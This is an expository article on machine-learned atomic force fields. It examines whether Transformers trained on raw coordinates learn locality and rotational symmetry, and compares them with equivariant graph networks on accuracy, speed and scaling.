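Atomic coordinates don't include edges, so the designer of a graph network has to choose which atoms to connect. Kreiman and colleagues skipped that step by training a nearly unmodified language-model architecture directly on the coordinates. They then checked whether its attention had become local.

### Energies, forces and cutoffs

The task is to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from their elements and positions. The force on an atom points in the direction it would move to lower the energy fastest. A program can use the forces to simulate how the atoms move by shifting each one a tiny distance, recomputing the forces, and repeating. Simulating 100 picoseconds (a ten-billionth of a second) can take 200,000 steps.

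Chemists usually calculate energies and forces with density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to quantum mechanics. Its running time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule makes each step take about eight times as long. A neural network trained on DFT results can give similar answers much faster. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a data set for this purpose, with more than 100 million DFT calculations that took 6.6 billion processor-core hours. The structures include pieces of proteins, metal complexes, electrolytes and small organic molecules. They have 2 to 350 atoms each, and 50 on average. Kreiman and colleagues trained on an official subset of about 4 million.

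Standard models join two atoms with an edge if they are closer than a fixed radius, often 6 ångströms (Å). For comparison, a carbon-carbon bond is about 1.5 Å long. The cutoff keeps the strongest interactions and limits the number of neighbours per atom, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

However, some interactions reach well beyond 6 Å. The energy between two charges falls as 1/r, the energy between two dipoles (molecules with a positive and a negative end) as 1/r³, and dispersion, a weak attraction between all atoms, as 1/r⁶. From 6 to 12 Å, these energies fall by factors of 2, 8 and 64. A 6 Å cutoff therefore omits little of the dispersion but much of the interaction between charges. Several layers of message passing can relay information through the atoms in between, but not across a gap wider than the cutoff.

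Levine and colleagues measured how much a cutoff reduces accuracy by moving the molecules in a cluster apart while keeping each molecule's shape fixed. A small version of eSEN, an equivariant graph network with a 6 Å cutoff, had an average energy error of 22 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) at short separations and 197 meV beyond about 6 Å. A wider cutoff can help. When they increased the cutoff of another graph network, GemNet-OC, from 6 to 12 Å, its error on the interaction energy between proteins and small molecules fell from 47 to 19 meV.

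### A language model for atoms

Kreiman and colleagues started from LLaMA-2, Meta's text Transformer. They removed its encoding of word positions, since the input already contains the atoms' coordinates. Each atom's token holds its element and its $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates. Other tokens give the molecule's total charge and spin or mark where a part of the input begins and ends. The model receives no distances, angles or cutoff.

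Kreiman and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they turned each molecule's atoms, energy and forces into a sequence of symbols, assigning each number to one of a fixed set of bins. The model learned to predict each symbol from the earlier ones, as in language modelling. It also received the exact numbers, because binning alone is too coarse for rare, extreme values. In the second stage, they removed the mask that hides later symbols, so every atom could attend to every other. They also replaced the output layer with two new ones and trained the model to predict exact energies and forces. Both stages used randomly rotated copies of the molecules.

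The coordinates are a complete positional hint because they determine every distance between atoms, and therefore the edge list for any cutoff. A short program could compute the distances and keep the pairs below 6 Å. This makes the task much easier than the one El and colleagues gave their unbiased models, which never received the edges. But the Transformer still has to learn to compute distances from the coordinates and to favour short ones, as in the Gaussian head described earlier.

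Despite the phrase "Without Physical Priors" in the paper's title, the model relies on some physical assumptions, though locality isn't one of them. It computes the total energy as a sum of contributions from single atoms, and it learns from the rotated copies that orientation doesn't matter.

### How attention falls with distance

To look for locality, Kreiman and colleagues grouped pairs of atoms by distance r and averaged the attention weights in each group. The average fell roughly as 1/r² in early layers and more slowly, roughly as 1/r, in later layers. Beyond about 20 Å the curves flattened, probably because the data contain few pairs that far apart.

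They point out that the electrostatic force between two charges also falls as 1/r², and the energy as 1/r. They also note that attention drops off at around 6 to 12 Å, where designers of graph networks usually put their cutoffs. These two comparisons fit together awkwardly, because a power law has no natural cutoff. Doubling the distance divides 1/r² by four at any starting distance. By 6 Å, such a curve has fallen to a sixteenth of its value at 1.5 Å, and by 12 Å to a sixty-fourth. Where it seems to level off depends partly on how one plots it.

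Averaging attention per pair also makes it look more local than it is, because there are more distant atoms than near ones. If atoms filled space evenly, the number at distance $r$ would grow as r², exactly cancelling a 1/r² decline in attention per pair, so the atoms between 6 and 12 Å would together get as much attention as all those within 6 Å. With a 1/r decline, they would get three times as much. Real molecules are small and irregular, so the effect is weaker, but the same effect hid the preference for nearby patches in high-resolution images.

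Differences in molecule size could also produce some of the decline. Suppose a data set contains ten molecules of 10 atoms, each less than 5 Å across, and one of 100 atoms, in which every atom has 10 others within 5 Å. If each atom attends equally to every atom in its molecule, each weight is 0.1 in the small molecules and 0.01 in the large one. The small molecules contribute 900 pairs within 5 Å and the large one contributes 1,000, so the average weight within that distance is about 0.053. Only the large molecule has pairs beyond 5 Å, so the average there is 0.01. Attention therefore appears to fall by a factor of about five with distance, even though distance has no effect on the weights within any molecule.

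Kreiman and colleagues don't describe a correction for molecule size. Still, size can't explain the whole pattern, because it affects every layer in the same way, and the decline is much steeper in the early layers than in the later ones.

### The radius that holds most of the attention

A second measure avoids the problem of pooling molecules of different sizes. For each atom $i$, Kreiman and colleagues found the smallest radius that contains 90% of its attention:

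$$R_i = \text{smallest } R \text{ such that } \sum_{j:\, |r_i - r_j| \le R} a_{ij} \ge 0.9,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that atom $i$ gives to atom $j$. They compared this radius with the atom's median distance to all the other atoms, which is larger for isolated atoms.

In early layers, the radius was nearly the same for crowded and isolated atoms, but in later layers it grew as atoms became more isolated. The same kind of radius was also calculated for two quantities from the DFT results. The radius in early layers matched the one for how far electrons spread between atoms, which is a short-range effect. The radius in later layers followed the one for the size of the electrostatic interaction between the atoms' charges.

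Kreiman and colleagues describe the widening in later layers as an adaptive cutoff, which a fixed radius cannot provide. But uniform attention would widen in the same way, because an isolated atom is further from the others. In a row of eleven atoms spaced 1 Å apart, each attending equally to the other ten, the middle atom has a median attention distance of 3 Å and a 90% radius of 5 Å, while an atom at the end has 5.5 Å and 9 Å. The nearly constant radius in early layers is better evidence of learned locality, since the model has to concentrate attention on nearby atoms to produce it.

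Some heads had much more specific patterns. One head in layer 1 attended almost entirely to the nearest atom. In layer 8, one head attended most to the fourth-nearest atom, and another attended most to atoms about 5 Å away. One head in layer 6 gave more attention to more distant atoms. Few designers would have thought to build in a preference for the fourth-nearest atom or the farthest one.

### From attention to influence

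These measurements don't show how much one atom affects the prediction for another. A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector computed from the attended atom, so the vector's length matters too. An atom with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, less than the 0.2 from an atom with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2. Later layers can amplify or discard either contribution.

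Attention to the non-atom tokens illustrates the difficulty. Atoms attended mostly to other atoms in the first nine layers, then shifted towards the tokens for charge and the markers between parts of the input. Kreiman and colleagues suggest that these tokens first collect information about the whole molecule and that atoms retrieve it later. They base this on the finding that the tokens gave over 60% of their own attention to atoms in the first nine layers. But the tokens could also be attention sinks that contribute little to the predictions. Bismuth checked for this in other molecular models by removing the attention, but Kreiman and colleagues report no such test.

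Researchers could block attention beyond 6 Å in the trained model's early layers and measure how much the force errors rise. They could also move one distant atom and check whether the predicted forces change as much as they do in DFT calculations.

Kreiman and colleagues ran one test of the second kind, on a pair of water molecules. As the distance between the molecules changed, the Transformer's predicted interaction energy closely followed the DFT curve and declined smoothly, without a jump at a cutoff. The small eSEN model was also accurate. This is direct evidence that the Transformer's output depends correctly on distance, though only for one simple system.

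### A test with known laws

In a more controlled experiment, Kreiman and colleagues replaced the DFT energies with energies from a formula. They kept the shapes of real molecules and defined the energy as

$$E = \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{1}{r_{ij}^{\alpha}},$$

with $\alpha$ equal to 1, 2 or 4. They trained a Transformer on each version and fitted a power law to its attention weights.

A larger $\alpha$ made attention decline more steeply. With little data and a small model, the fitted exponents were far from the true ones but closely correlated with them ($R^2 = 0.98$). A high correlation is weak evidence here because there are only three exponents, and it doesn't show that the fitted values are the right size. Fitted values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would correlate perfectly with 1, 2 and 4, even though each is a fifth of the true value. As the data and model grew, the fitted exponents moved towards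 the true values but remained somewhat too low, especially for $\alpha = 4$.

This is stronger evidence than the attention curves from the DFT-trained model. The molecules have the same sizes and shapes in all three versions, so size and shape can't explain why the exponents differ. The energy law must have caused the difference through training. The experiment also shows that scale affects what attention learns, although data and model size grew together.

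In the real task, DFT energies don't reduce to one term per pair of atoms, so attention has no single correct exponent to match. Even in the synthetic task, the attention weights need not equal the terms of the energy formula, because the network can compute functions of distance in its other layers. A head whose weights fall as 1/r² on real molecules may therefore compute something quite different from an electrostatic force.

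### Accuracy compared with graph networks

Kreiman and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter Transformer with the small, 6-million-parameter eSEN model. Both were trained on the same 4 million structures with about the same amount of computation, though the paper gives eSEN's total only to the nearest power of ten. The test molecules had chemical compositions absent from the training data.

The Transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. The paper calls this "competitive". That is fair for energies, but the Transformer was clearly worse on forces, which a simulation uses at every step.

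The small eSEN is also one of the weaker graph networks for this data set. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) lists the same eSEN figures beside those of stronger models trained on the same 4 million structures. One is the paper's own model, AllScAIP, which combines attention among nearby atoms with attention among all atoms.

| Model | Parameters | Energy error (meV) | Force error (meV/Å) |
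|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 billion | 118.0 | 18.35 |
| eSEN, small | 6 million | 129.8 | 13.01 |
| eSEN, medium | 51 million | 76.6 | 6.78 |
| GemNet-OC | 39 million | 57.8 | 8.98 |
| AllScAIP, medium | 85 million | 44.4 | 7.51 |

GemNet-OC's errors were about half as large as the plain Transformer's on both measures, so 4 million structures contain enough information for much better predictions than the Transformer made. The table can't show which design makes the best use of training compute, because only the first two models were trained with similar amounts.

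A higher force error doesn't always make a simulation less accurate. Kreiman and colleagues simulated ten molecules for 100 picoseconds and measured how often atoms were at each distance from one another. Compared with a simulation by UMA-S, a larger model trained on much more data, the Transformer's distribution had an error of 0.040, while those of two small eSEN versions had errors of 0.065 and 0.077. The UMA-S reference is itself a neural network, though, and ten molecules are a small sample.

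### Rotation and order

Unlike eSEN, the Transformer has no built-in rotational equivariance, so it has to learn that forces rotate with the molecule. Kreiman and colleagues rotated molecules and compared the model's new force predictions with rotated versions of its original ones. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and the measure ignores differences in the strength of the force. The model was trained on randomly rotated molecules throughout, which directly encouraged it to learn this symmetry.

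The final model ignores the order of the atoms because it has neither a mask nor an encoding of the order. To test whether a model could also learn this from training, Kreiman and colleagues added a rotary encoding of each atom's place in the list. After training, shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, under 5% of the model's error. The Transformer had mostly learned to ignore an irrelevant hint, which matters as much to Joshi's argument as learning to use a relevant one.

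### What scale adds

Kreiman and colleagues observed some of the physical patterns even with little data, so locality may not need a very large training set. Large Vision Transformers, by contrast, needed more images than ImageNet provides. Exact coordinates may explain the difference, since a Vision Transformer has to learn which patches are neighbours.

Larger models and longer training improve accuracy. Kreiman and colleagues trained models of 5, 30 and 90 million parameters for one to six passes through the 4 million structures and fitted a power law to their errors. The fit accurately predicted the error of a 306-million-parameter model that they had left out. In the first training stage, the error kept falling in a similar way up to 1 billion parameters. Because the set of molecules was fixed, these fits don't show how many molecules a Transformer needs to learn locality, and a lower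 error need not mean more local attention.

The AllScAIP experiments come closer to testing Joshi's claim, because Qu and colleagues varied the data, the model size and the positional hints. One hint gives the angles between nearby atoms as input to the attention among them. The other adds a learned function of distance to the attention scores among all atoms. The table shows the energy error with and without both hints.

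| Training structures | Parameters | With hints (meV) | Without hints (meV) | Effect of hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 35 million | 85.2 | 102.9 | 17% lower |
| 4 million | 85 million | 59.7 | 75.2 | 21% lower |
| 102 million | 35 million | 48.6 | 57.9 | 16% lower |
| 102 million | 85 million | 37.3 | 36.1 | 3% higher |

The hints became unnecessary for energies only when both the data and the model were large. More data alone was not enough for the small model, which gained almost as much from the hints with 102 million structures as with 4 million. Similarly, the hints lowered force errors by 8% to 9% in the first three rows and by about 2.5% in the last.

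The apparent reversal in the last row is probably noise. When Qu and colleagues removed only one hint from that model, the energy error rose to 41.7 or 42.7 meV, higher than with both hints or neither. It would be odd if each hint helped only when the other was present, so differences of a few meV between runs probably don't mean much. The models trained on the larger data set also processed about three times as many structures (10 passes through 102 million, against 80 through 4 million), which mixes the effect of new data with that of longer training.

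These results concern angles and distances, not locality itself. Every version of AllScAIP keeps its local stage, which connects each atom to a limited number of neighbours within a smooth cutoff and uses their distances as input, so the paper doesn't show how the model would perform without that stage. The AllScAIP paper lists locality among the properties that are hard to learn with high precision, although Qu and Aditi Krishnapriyan also co-wrote Kreiman's paper.

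AllScAIP also suggests that attention becomes local only when the rest of the network doesn't already handle local interactions. In a protein fragment of 342 atoms, the average attention in the last all-atom layer was almost the same at every distance, although some heads were local. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' hybrid image models likewise had fewer very local heads. At the larger scale, adding the all-atom stage to the 85-million-parameter model without hints still cut the energy error for biomolecules from 63.9 to 22.4 meV.

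*How simple can you go?* (Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of training data in a different way. Its model, MD-ET, has no cutoff, but each token represents a pair of atoms and includes the distance between them, which is a stronger hint than Kreiman's Transformer gets. Eissler and colleagues trained one version on about 30 million structures and then briefly on xxMD, a set of four molecules undergoing reactions, and another on xxMD alone.

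For azobenzene, one of the four molecules, MD-ET's force error was 211 meV/Å without pre-training and 38 with it. The error was 85 for MACE, an equivariant graph network trained only on xxMD. On all four molecules, MACE was more accurate than the directly trained MD-ET and less accurate than the pre-trained one. MACE's built-in structure helped when data was scarce, and pre-training more than made up for MD-ET's lack of it. But MACE wasn't trained on the extra 30 million structures, so the experiment doesn't show that MD-ET would still be more accurate if both models were.

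Other designers still find it useful to guide attention. *OmniMol* (Elsharkawy, Mikuni and colleagues, 2026) adapts a particle physics Transformer to small molecules. All atoms can attend to one another, but a positional hint, in the form of a bias based on the physics of each pair, steers attention towards relevant neighbours.

### Speed and the hardware lottery

Kreiman's Transformer has over 150 times as many parameters as the small eSEN, but it runs faster. On the same type of graphics processor, the Transformer took 17.2 milliseconds to make one prediction for a system of 100 atoms, while eSEN took 26.3. It also trained faster, at 42,000 atoms per second compared with 32,000.

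Part of the explanation is that parameter counts are a poor measure of computation. A graph network may reuse the same parameters for every edge, so even a small network can need many operations. The other part is that graphics processors are very good at multiplying large, regular matrices, which is most of what a Transformer does. A graph network has to look up each atom's neighbours in a list, gather their vectors from different places in memory, and add the results back in the right places. Joshi calls the Transformer's operations dense and the graph network's sparse, and writes that graph networks are orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware, except on very sparse or extremely large graphs.

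Joshi therefore describes Transformers as graph networks that are "currently winning the hardware lottery". The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware. Suppose a Transformer needs twice as many operations as a graph network to reach the same error, but the hardware performs them three times as fast. The Transformer reaches that error in two-thirds of the time, even though its inductive bias is worse. If researchers then put more effort into software and chips for Transformers, the advantage grows.

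The Transformer's hardware advantage is another possible explanation for its success, and it doesn't require the model to learn everything a graph network has built in. To separate the two explanations, researchers can compare models at equal numbers of operations, which removes the hardware advantage, and then at equal running time, which includes it. Kreiman and colleagues did roughly the first comparison and found that the Transformer predicted energies better but forces worse. Because the Transformer is faster, it could train more in the same time, but they don't report how much that would reduce its force error.

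Joshi links the hardware argument to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Kreiman and colleagues cite the same essay in arguing that general learning methods can discover inductive biases from data, perhaps including more flexible ones than people would design. The head that attends to the fourth-nearest atom may be one, if the model's predictions depend on it. But Sutton's argument is about general methods with growing amounts of data and computation. With only 4 million structures, the specialised models in the table above are still well ahead.

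The speed advantage also depends on the size of the system. With ten times as many atoms, a Transformer has a hundred times as many pairs to process, while a graph network with a fixed cutoff has only about ten times as many edges. But at 1,000 atoms, attention among all atoms slowed the 85-million-parameter AllScAIP by only about 7%, and it took up most of the running time only in systems of tens of thousands of atoms. Removing the two positional hints, by contrast, made the model 3.6 times as fast, so even a hint that slightly improves accuracy may not be worth the extra running time.

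A model can also suit the hardware without giving up locality. Hardware processes regular arrays more efficiently than irregular lists, and a neighbourhood can be stored as either. AllScAIP's local stage puts each atom and up to a fixed number of neighbours into a regular array, then processes it with the same optimised attention routines that language models use.

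## Symmetry: whether scale replaces built-in equivariance

A plain Transformer leaves out other assumptions besides locality. The eSEN network in the molecular comparisons also has rotational equivariance built in, so the forces it predicts rotate exactly with the molecule.

Symmetry and locality are independent, so a Transformer can learn one without the other. Locality limits which atoms or pixels can influence one another, while symmetry requires a network to treat transformed copies of an input alike, however far apart the interacting parts are. A convolution has both properties because its window is small and it uses the same weights at every position. With separate weights for each position, it would still be local but no longer equivariant to shifts. Attention whose scores depend only on the distances between atoms respects rotational symmetry even if it gives the most weight to the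 farthest atom.

### Building symmetry in or teaching it

To build in rotational equivariance, a designer can restrict what the network computes. Suppose the predicted force on atom $i$ is

$$F_i = \sum_j w(d_{ij})\, r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the arrow from atom $i$ to atom $j$, $d_{ij}$ is its length, and $w$ is a learned function. In two dimensions, take neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 2) with weights 3 and 1. The force is (3, 2). After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the neighbours are at (0, 1) and (−2, 0), and the force is (−2, 3), which is the old force after the same turn. Training can change $w$ but cannot break the symmetry.

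Now suppose the network also doubles the horizontal part of the force. It predicts (6, 2) before the turn and (−4, 3) after it, but turning the first prediction would give (−2, 6). A network with separate weights for each direction has to learn to make those weights equal.

Arrows alone miss some information. If an atom has two identical neighbours on opposite sides, their arrows cancel, and the sum is the same as for an atom with no neighbours. Some equivariant networks therefore use tensors of higher order. A tensor of order 0 is a plain number, such as a distance, and one of order 1 is an arrow. A tensor of order 2 has five components and can record the axis along which the two neighbours lie. Higher orders describe finer angular detail but don't make the network more symmetric, because a network that uses only arrows can already be exactly equivariant.

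The usual way to teach a model symmetry is augmentation, which rotates each training molecule at random and rotates the target forces with it. A symmetry loss penalizes the model during training when its predictions for rotated copies are wrong or inconsistent. With both methods, the architecture can still break the symmetry.

Whether to build in equivariance depends partly on speed. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) reports that equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, partly because their code is less optimised. Other symmetries can be built in with almost no extra computation. Designers can handle translation by placing each molecule's centre at the origin, and they can make a Transformer ignore the order of its inputs by leaving out the positional encoding. Few designers leave these symmetries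 to training, so the debate is mostly about rotation.

### How quickly models learn rotation

Shen and colleagues measured how much of a model's error comes from imperfect symmetry. They rotate a molecule, run the model, and rotate the output back. An equivariant model gives the same answer for every rotation. For any other model, let $f_T$ be the answer under rotation $T$, $\bar f$ the average over all rotations, and $y$ the correct answer. The average squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

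$$\text{average of } \|f_T - y\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar f - y\|^2 \;+\; \text{average of } \|f_T - \bar f\|^2.$$

If the correct value is 10 and the model predicts 7 for half of the rotations and 9 for the rest, the average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The average prediction, 8, has a squared error of 4. The remaining 1, or 20% of the total, comes from the variation in predictions across rotations.

In three molecular models, this share fell to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For EScAIP, which predicts forces, it reached 0.1%. The drop took about as many steps with 500 training molecules as with 950,000, so learning the symmetry did not require a large data set. Random rotations can supply endless new examples of the symmetry from the same molecules. But with only 500 or 5,000 molecules, EScAIP's symmetry error grew again later in training.

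Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. Near the start of training, the symmetry part of the loss had a condition number 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the rest. The condition number is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, and gradient descent usually progresses faster when this ratio is small.

EScAIP is an easy case because its internal features are already unaffected by rotation. Only its last step, which uses separate weights for the three directions, has to learn the symmetry. Proteína, a Transformer-based model that generates protein backbones, works directly on coordinates and is closer to a plain Transformer. After a million training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for between 0.04% and about 6% of its loss, depending on how much noise was added to the input. This fits Kreiman and colleagues' finding that their Transformer's predicted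 forces rotated almost exactly with the molecule.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how attention produces this behaviour. They trained a two-layer Transformer with one head per layer to classify three-dimensional shapes from point coordinates. The model learned to ignore rotation, shifting or scaling from a few transformed copies of each shape. It needed many more copies for transformations that change angles, such as stretching along one axis, and still learned them less well. On a data set of everyday objects, combinations such as rotation with shifting were also harder to learn than either alone.

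Dot products help explain why rotation is easy. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, and attention scores are dot products of transformed inputs. If the product of the matrices $Q$ and $K$ treats all directions alike, rotating the inputs doesn't change the scores. In the trained models, rotating the input barely changed the attention maps.

The model seems to handle shifts by using one point as a landmark. In the first layer, nearly all points attended to the same point, and the attention output tended to point opposite to the vectors it was added to. This suggests that the model subtracts the landmark's position from every point, leaving relative coordinates that a shift does not affect. The model thus learned a symmetry that is built into convolutions, but it did not learn local attention. Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not intervene on the landmark to confirm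 that the predictions depend on it.

### Scaling laws for force fields

The strongest evidence that built-in equivariance is still useful, even if training removes nearly all of the inconsistency, comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million neutral molecules from OMol25, the collection Kreiman and colleagues also drew their data from. Each network saw each molecule once. The researchers then measured a combined error in energies and forces on 27,000 other molecules.

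For each kind of network, they trained models of many sizes and found the lowest error reached with each amount of compute $C$. These errors closely followed a power law, $\text{error} = F\,C^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the scaling exponent. The last two columns of the table come from their fitted curves. A petaFLOP here is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Largest model | Compute exponent | Error at 1 petaFLOP | Error at 100 petaFLOPs |
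|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw arrows, no constraint | 79 million parameters | 0.142 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 63 million | 0.173 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | Only distances and angles | 8.3 million | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| eSEN | Tensors up to order 4 | 3.7 million | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

With an exponent of 0.14, 100 times more compute divides the error by $100^{0.14}$, or about 1.9. With an exponent of 0.40, it divides the error by about 6.3. The ratio between the two errors grows by a factor of about 3.3 with every hundredfold increase in compute. On the fitted curves, however, GemNet-OC has a lower error than eSEN, the network with the highest exponent, until about 12 petaFLOPs.

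The exponents rise in the same order for data, from 0.31 to 0.75, and for parameters, from 0.28 to 0.82. The steeper slopes also appeared when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware instead of counting operations. This matters because equivariant networks often use graphics processors less efficiently. In a test on a more varied set of 4 million structures, including metal complexes and pieces of biological molecules, eSEN's exponent was again much higher than the unconstrained network's.

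Adding a symmetry loss to the unconstrained network did not produce the same benefit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh computed this loss using five rotated copies of each molecule. Error then fell slightly faster with more data and more slowly with more parameters, while the compute exponent stayed the same. Because each step processed six versions of each molecule, the network needed about six times as much compute to reach the same error. At a compute exponent of 0.14, this corresponds to about 29% higher error for the same compute. They tried only one form of symmetry loss, which closely resembles augmentation.

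Augmentation did help when data was scarce. When the researchers trained the unconstrained network on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes without random rotations, it eventually memorised its training data and stopped following the power law. Adding the rotations restored an exponent of about 0.14, as if the network were training on new molecules. But eSEN's lead kept growing with compute in this setting too.

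They also tried averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over up to 32 rotations, which removes most of the inconsistency. The error barely fell, and it still declined with model size at the same rate. Inconsistency under rotation therefore accounts for little of the gap. This result agrees with Shen's measurements, but those show only how much a trained model would gain from averaging its answers, which can be far less than it would gain from a different architecture.

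*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports better results with a different way of teaching symmetry. Its method, TransIP, uses a learned network to make the model's internal vectors change consistently when the molecule rotates. Accuracy improved as this consistency improved, whereas a version with augmentation alone got worse as the model grew. The link between accuracy and consistency comes from comparing training sets of 1, 2 and 4 million structures, so more data could have improved both without one causing the other.

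### What the exponents measure

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave models to learn symmetry on their own, especially at large scale. Their results clearly show that architecture can change the scaling exponent, but show less clearly how much of that change comes from symmetry.

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, so most of the increase in the table is among symmetric networks. Moving from the unconstrained network to EGNN comes closest to adding symmetry alone, and it raises the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. With a hundredfold increase in compute, the error would fall by a factor of 1.9 for the unconstrained network and 2.2 for EGNN.

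The rest of the increase probably comes from richer descriptions of how atoms are arranged. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles but has a higher exponent than EGNN, which carries vectors. One likely reason is that GemNet-OC's messages depend on four atoms at a time instead of two. It also connects atoms up to 10 Å apart, with up to 50 neighbours each, while the other networks stop at 6 Å and 30 neighbours. GemNet-OC has 4 layers, the unconstrained network has 5 and the others have 12. The cleanest comparison is between versions of eSEN, because they are all equivariant. Raising the highest tensor order from 2 to 4 gave eSEN more angular detail and increased the exponent.

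The models were also small. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh stopped enlarging each one when it filled the memory of a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor. This limited eSEN to 3.7 million parameters, while the medium eSEN in the earlier molecular comparison has 51 million. The fits assume that error can fall to zero, and nobody knows whether the slopes continue at much larger sizes.

All four networks pass messages only between nearby atoms, so these experiments don't test whether a Transformer can learn locality. Even the unconstrained network has translation and permutation symmetry built in, and it performed worse when the researchers removed the translation symmetry.

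They did try a plain Transformer that received atomic coordinates and attended to all atoms, but its error soon stopped falling, so they left it out of the scaling study. Kreiman and colleagues, however, successfully trained a similar design on structures from the same collection, after first training it to predict sequences of symbols. So the failure probably reflects the training procedure more than a general limit of Transformers.

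### A comparison with fewer differences

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that are more alike, a standard Transformer and the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr). Both use attention among all tokens, but GATr represents points, directions and rotations in a way that makes it equivariant to rotation, reflection and translation.

The task is to predict how solid objects move and collide. The data come from 400,000 simulated scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects. Each object's surface is made of triangles, and each triangle is a token, for about 5,500 tokens per scene. A model takes the scene at two moments as input and predicts the positions at a third. In both models, half of the attention heads use a mask that confines them to a single object, and the output stage keeps every object rigid.

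With abundant data, GATr's error was about half the standard Transformer's at every compute budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. The fitted exponents were 0.236 for GATr and 0.268 for the standard Transformer, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the two curves are roughly parallel. The central estimates imply that the curves would meet near $10^{27}$ operations, but that is too far beyond the experiments to count as a prediction.

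A factor of two in error corresponds to a large difference in compute, because at an exponent of 0.268 the standard Transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its error. In practice, the advantage could be much smaller, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time.

One experiment fixed compute at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct examples. The standard Transformer fell much further behind GATr when it saw the same few examples thousands of times. Augmenting the data with random rotations and other symmetry transformations made it as data-efficient as GATr. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and GATr kept its lead. Augmentation therefore made up for a shortage of examples but didn't help the standard Transformer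 learn more from each operation.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite this work as showing that augmented models can match equivariant ones given enough compute, but the match depended on repeating a small data set many times. On fresh data, the equivariant model stayed ahead in both studies at every compute budget where they compared the two.

The studies differ in whether the equivariant models' lead grows with scale. One explanation is that Brehmer's models differ mainly in symmetry, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's best network also has much finer angular detail than their unconstrained one. If so, the results are fairly close, because adding symmetry alone changed the exponent little in either study. But the tasks also differ, and equivariance made error fall faster with added parameters for molecules but more slowly for colliding objects. Training GATr and a standard Transformer on the 34 million molecules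 would settle the matter.

### Protein structure prediction

The best-known model to drop equivariant layers is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the 3D structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, gave each amino acid a local coordinate frame and used attention scores that don't change when the whole protein rotates.

AlphaFold 3 instead uses diffusion, in which a network learns to remove random noise from atomic positions. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that this network takes in randomly rotated and shifted structures and works on their raw coordinates with no equivariant processing. They had found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly, and that its local frames were awkward to extend from proteins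 to other molecules.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the earlier AlphaFold version for protein complexes, but this doesn't show that removing equivariance helped, because Abramson and colleagues also changed the training data, the objective and most of the network. AlphaFold 3 also isn't a plain Transformer, since 48 specialised blocks process a table with an entry for every pair of tokens before it generates any coordinates.

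*SimpleFold* (2025) goes further by removing the pair table. It predicts protein structures with general-purpose Transformer blocks and learns the symmetries from training data. Its accuracy improved steadily with scale, and the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, is competitive on standard tests. These results show that a structure predictor can work well without built-in rotation symmetry, but they don't show how much compute an equivariant model of similar quality would need.

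Equivariant layers remain in use for related tasks. *Predicting directional flexibility in proteins* (2026) reuses AlphaFold 2's rotation-invariant attention to predict how far, and in which directions, each part of a known protein structure moves. The predicted motions must rotate with the input structure, as forces do. A model that predicts structure from an amino acid sequence is less constrained, because any orientation of the finished protein is equally correct. It still benefits from consistency across orientations while removing noise, but a small error in overall orientation does not harm the final answer.

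### Shifts in images

The most important symmetry in image models is translation, and convolutional networks are less equivariant to it than their design suggests. They usually shrink the image as it passes through the network, for example by keeping every second value. If a row of pixels is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 0, 0. If the pattern moves by one pixel, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of 0, 0, 0. This is an example of aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern. The simple nonlinear functions between layers can also cause aliasing, and Transformers contain such functions too.

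Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the effect in 410 trained image classifiers. The Lie derivative is the rate at which a model violates a symmetry as the transformation begins. If $T_t$ shifts an image by a distance $t$, it is

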